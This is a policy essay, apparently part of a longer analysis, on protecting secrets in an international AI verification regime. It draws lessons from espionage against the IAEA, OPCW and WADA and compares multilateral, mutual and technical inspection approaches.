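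The GRU's close-access teams succeeded most often in hotels, a risk that travel rules would address. Inspectors could travel with an empty laptop, use their own mobile connection instead of the hotel's, and leave case files at home. Such rules would have made the Canadian anti-doping official in Lausanne much safer. They cost little, but they do not protect against interception at the other end of a call, as the Americans may have done with ElBaradei.

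An inspectorate cannot erase what staff remember, so it may have to restrict their later careers. Harack and colleagues suggest that people who see sensitive data could be banned for some years from working for any state or leading AI company. They add that in extreme cases staff might have to live and work for years in places cut off from outside networks, but they think this would be unworkable in most situations. Even a temporary employment ban would make recruitment hard, because few people who can judge a training method would want to leave the industry for long.

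Choosing a host state involves a trade-off between neutrality and protection. Harack and colleagues favour neutral territory for the sealed computers, perhaps in several countries, and would let either side wipe the machines if it feared an attack. But a capable intelligence service and a British tip helped the Netherlands catch the GRU in the hotel car park next to the OPCW, and a neutral host might have neither. A reasonable compromise would be to choose a host with a strong intelligence service, oblige it by treaty to report cyber threats at once, as Luxembourg must for the Red Cross, and keep it from holding any of the keys.

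Hashes and signatures can also expose altered documents. A hash deposited in 2001 would have exposed any later change to the closing date of the company that ran Iran's Gachin uranium mine, although the company would have needed a reason to deposit one. In 2016, WADA could have used signatures to show that some of the athletes' files online did not match its own, without publishing the real ones. But the same check would have proved that the remaining files were genuine, so the athletes could not have cast doubt on them. An inspectorate can reduce this problem by keeping its register of hashes private and checking a document only for the person it concerns or for an agreed judge. A thief who has a valid signature for a stolen file could still prove that the file is genuine.

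### An agreed way to investigate leaks

Iran's accusations against the IAEA have lasted more than a decade partly because nobody had agreed beforehand who would investigate them. When the agency said in 2012 that it did not know Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, outsiders had no way to check. Members of an AI inspectorate could agree on a procedure and appoint a small panel of examiners before the first dispute. The inspectorate would log who opened which file, and could send a hash of the log to every member each day so that nobody could rewrite it unnoticed. An accuser would have to name the information, the rough date and the harm. Within a fixed time, the panel would say whether the inspectorate had held the information and whether anyone had opened it without good reason.

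Mohammad Eslami's charge that Rafael Grossi passed unspecified information to Iran's enemies would not have met that standard. Neither would the IAEA's accusation, as published, that Iran had collected agency documents. The panel could see the evidence in confidence, so both sides would have less excuse for vague accusations.

The panel could not prove that an inspector had never described a person in conversation. A state might also misuse the panel by claiming a leak about someone it suspects of being a whistleblower, then waiting to hear whether the inspectorate has a file on that person. The panel should therefore refuse all questions about informants, even though this would make a real leak about one harder to expose.

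### Four positions

Supporters of a multilateral inspectorate with deep access worry most about hidden work. The IAEA found undeclared uranium in Iran because its inspectors took their own samples. Scher and Thiergart add that physical access can often replace unfinished technology, so inspectors could start counting chips while engineers were still building sealed computers. An international body's accusations can also carry weight with countries outside a quarrel. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. Institutions ran about a fifth of all the mechanisms but nine of the 13 for challenge inspections, which follow a suspicion of cheating. The sample is small and covers what treaties provide for, not how well inspections went. The weakness of this position is that every extra inspector and member state could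 leak secrets.

A second group of proposals would have rival governments inspect each other. In the same data, the parties did the checking themselves in 58 of 61 mechanisms under two-sided agreements. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues) scored treaties on the strength of their verification, and three between Washington and Moscow ranked highest, with START I at 59 out of 100. Fear of retaliation helps keep such inspections honest, because a government that abuses its access can expect to lose it. Each side can also choose, vet and protect its own inspectors. Reports do not go to 193 governments, and no central headquarters holds every party's secrets.

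The scores support this position less than they first appear to, because the researchers chose the weights themselves and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the IAEA verified, came fourth with 49. Rival inspectors would also probably include intelligence officers, which matters more when they inspect a building where an American or Chinese company keeps its best training methods than when they count missiles. Other states would have to trust both governments' account of the result, although a superintelligent system built by either would affect them too.

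Supporters of technical checks that transfer almost no data argue that software, unlike a human inspector, can be guaranteed to retain nothing. Harack points out that both sides can read a program down to the last byte to confirm this. If this works, a spy who gets into the inspectorate finds little except hashes and verdicts, and a state no longer has to decide whether it trusts the staff. Developers might even welcome the system, since it could also show customers that a company deletes their data. The objections are that the technology is not ready, that a great power might break it, and that it cannot find undeclared work. Time and money can probably reduce the first two problems, but finding undeclared work requires people.

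There is also a serious case that the risk of leaks makes any intrusive regime unacceptable. A developer cannot recall stolen weights, though an inspectorate can replace stolen questions. Iran declared its enrichment sites and they were later bombed, though their location was never much of a secret. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, makes the best argument for this position but does not accept its conclusion. He warns that even narrow compliance data gives something away, since a series of simple confirmations can show how often a laboratory trains models, and an adversary can store them to study later with better AI. A state that fears this will share less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating. Opponents at home then use the doubt to demand stricter inspections, and the fear of spying grows again.

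This pessimism has some historical support. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recalls that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. The convention still has no standing inspectorate, although Daley notes that disputes over biodefence and export controls also played a part. But spies can target AI companies without inspections, so refusing inspections removes only the extra risk that inspectors create and leaves each government guessing what its rivals are building. Daley wants monitoring systems whose designers can demonstrate how much information the systems reveal under attack, beyond whether a party is complying.

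### Where they part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a state could hide a dangerous project. If such projects need tens of thousands of chips, chip tracking and sealed computers together might be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that trend held for five years, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 41. Inspectors could no longer rely on finding large buildings. That would make the case for interviews, warrants and informants much stronger, but it would also increase the fear of what inspectors might leak.

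The four camps also differ over whom they would rather depend on. A government that trusts its own officers more than an international staff will prefer mutual inspection, and one that trusts neither will wait for the technology. A smaller country may have no intelligence service able to inspect a superpower, so it will probably choose the international body despite the leaks. A government far ahead in AI has the least reason to accept any of these options, as Daley notes, because warning its rivals would reduce its advantage.

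Even with better technology, governments will have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but more inspections also meant more chances to spy. The talks had other problems, but the two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.
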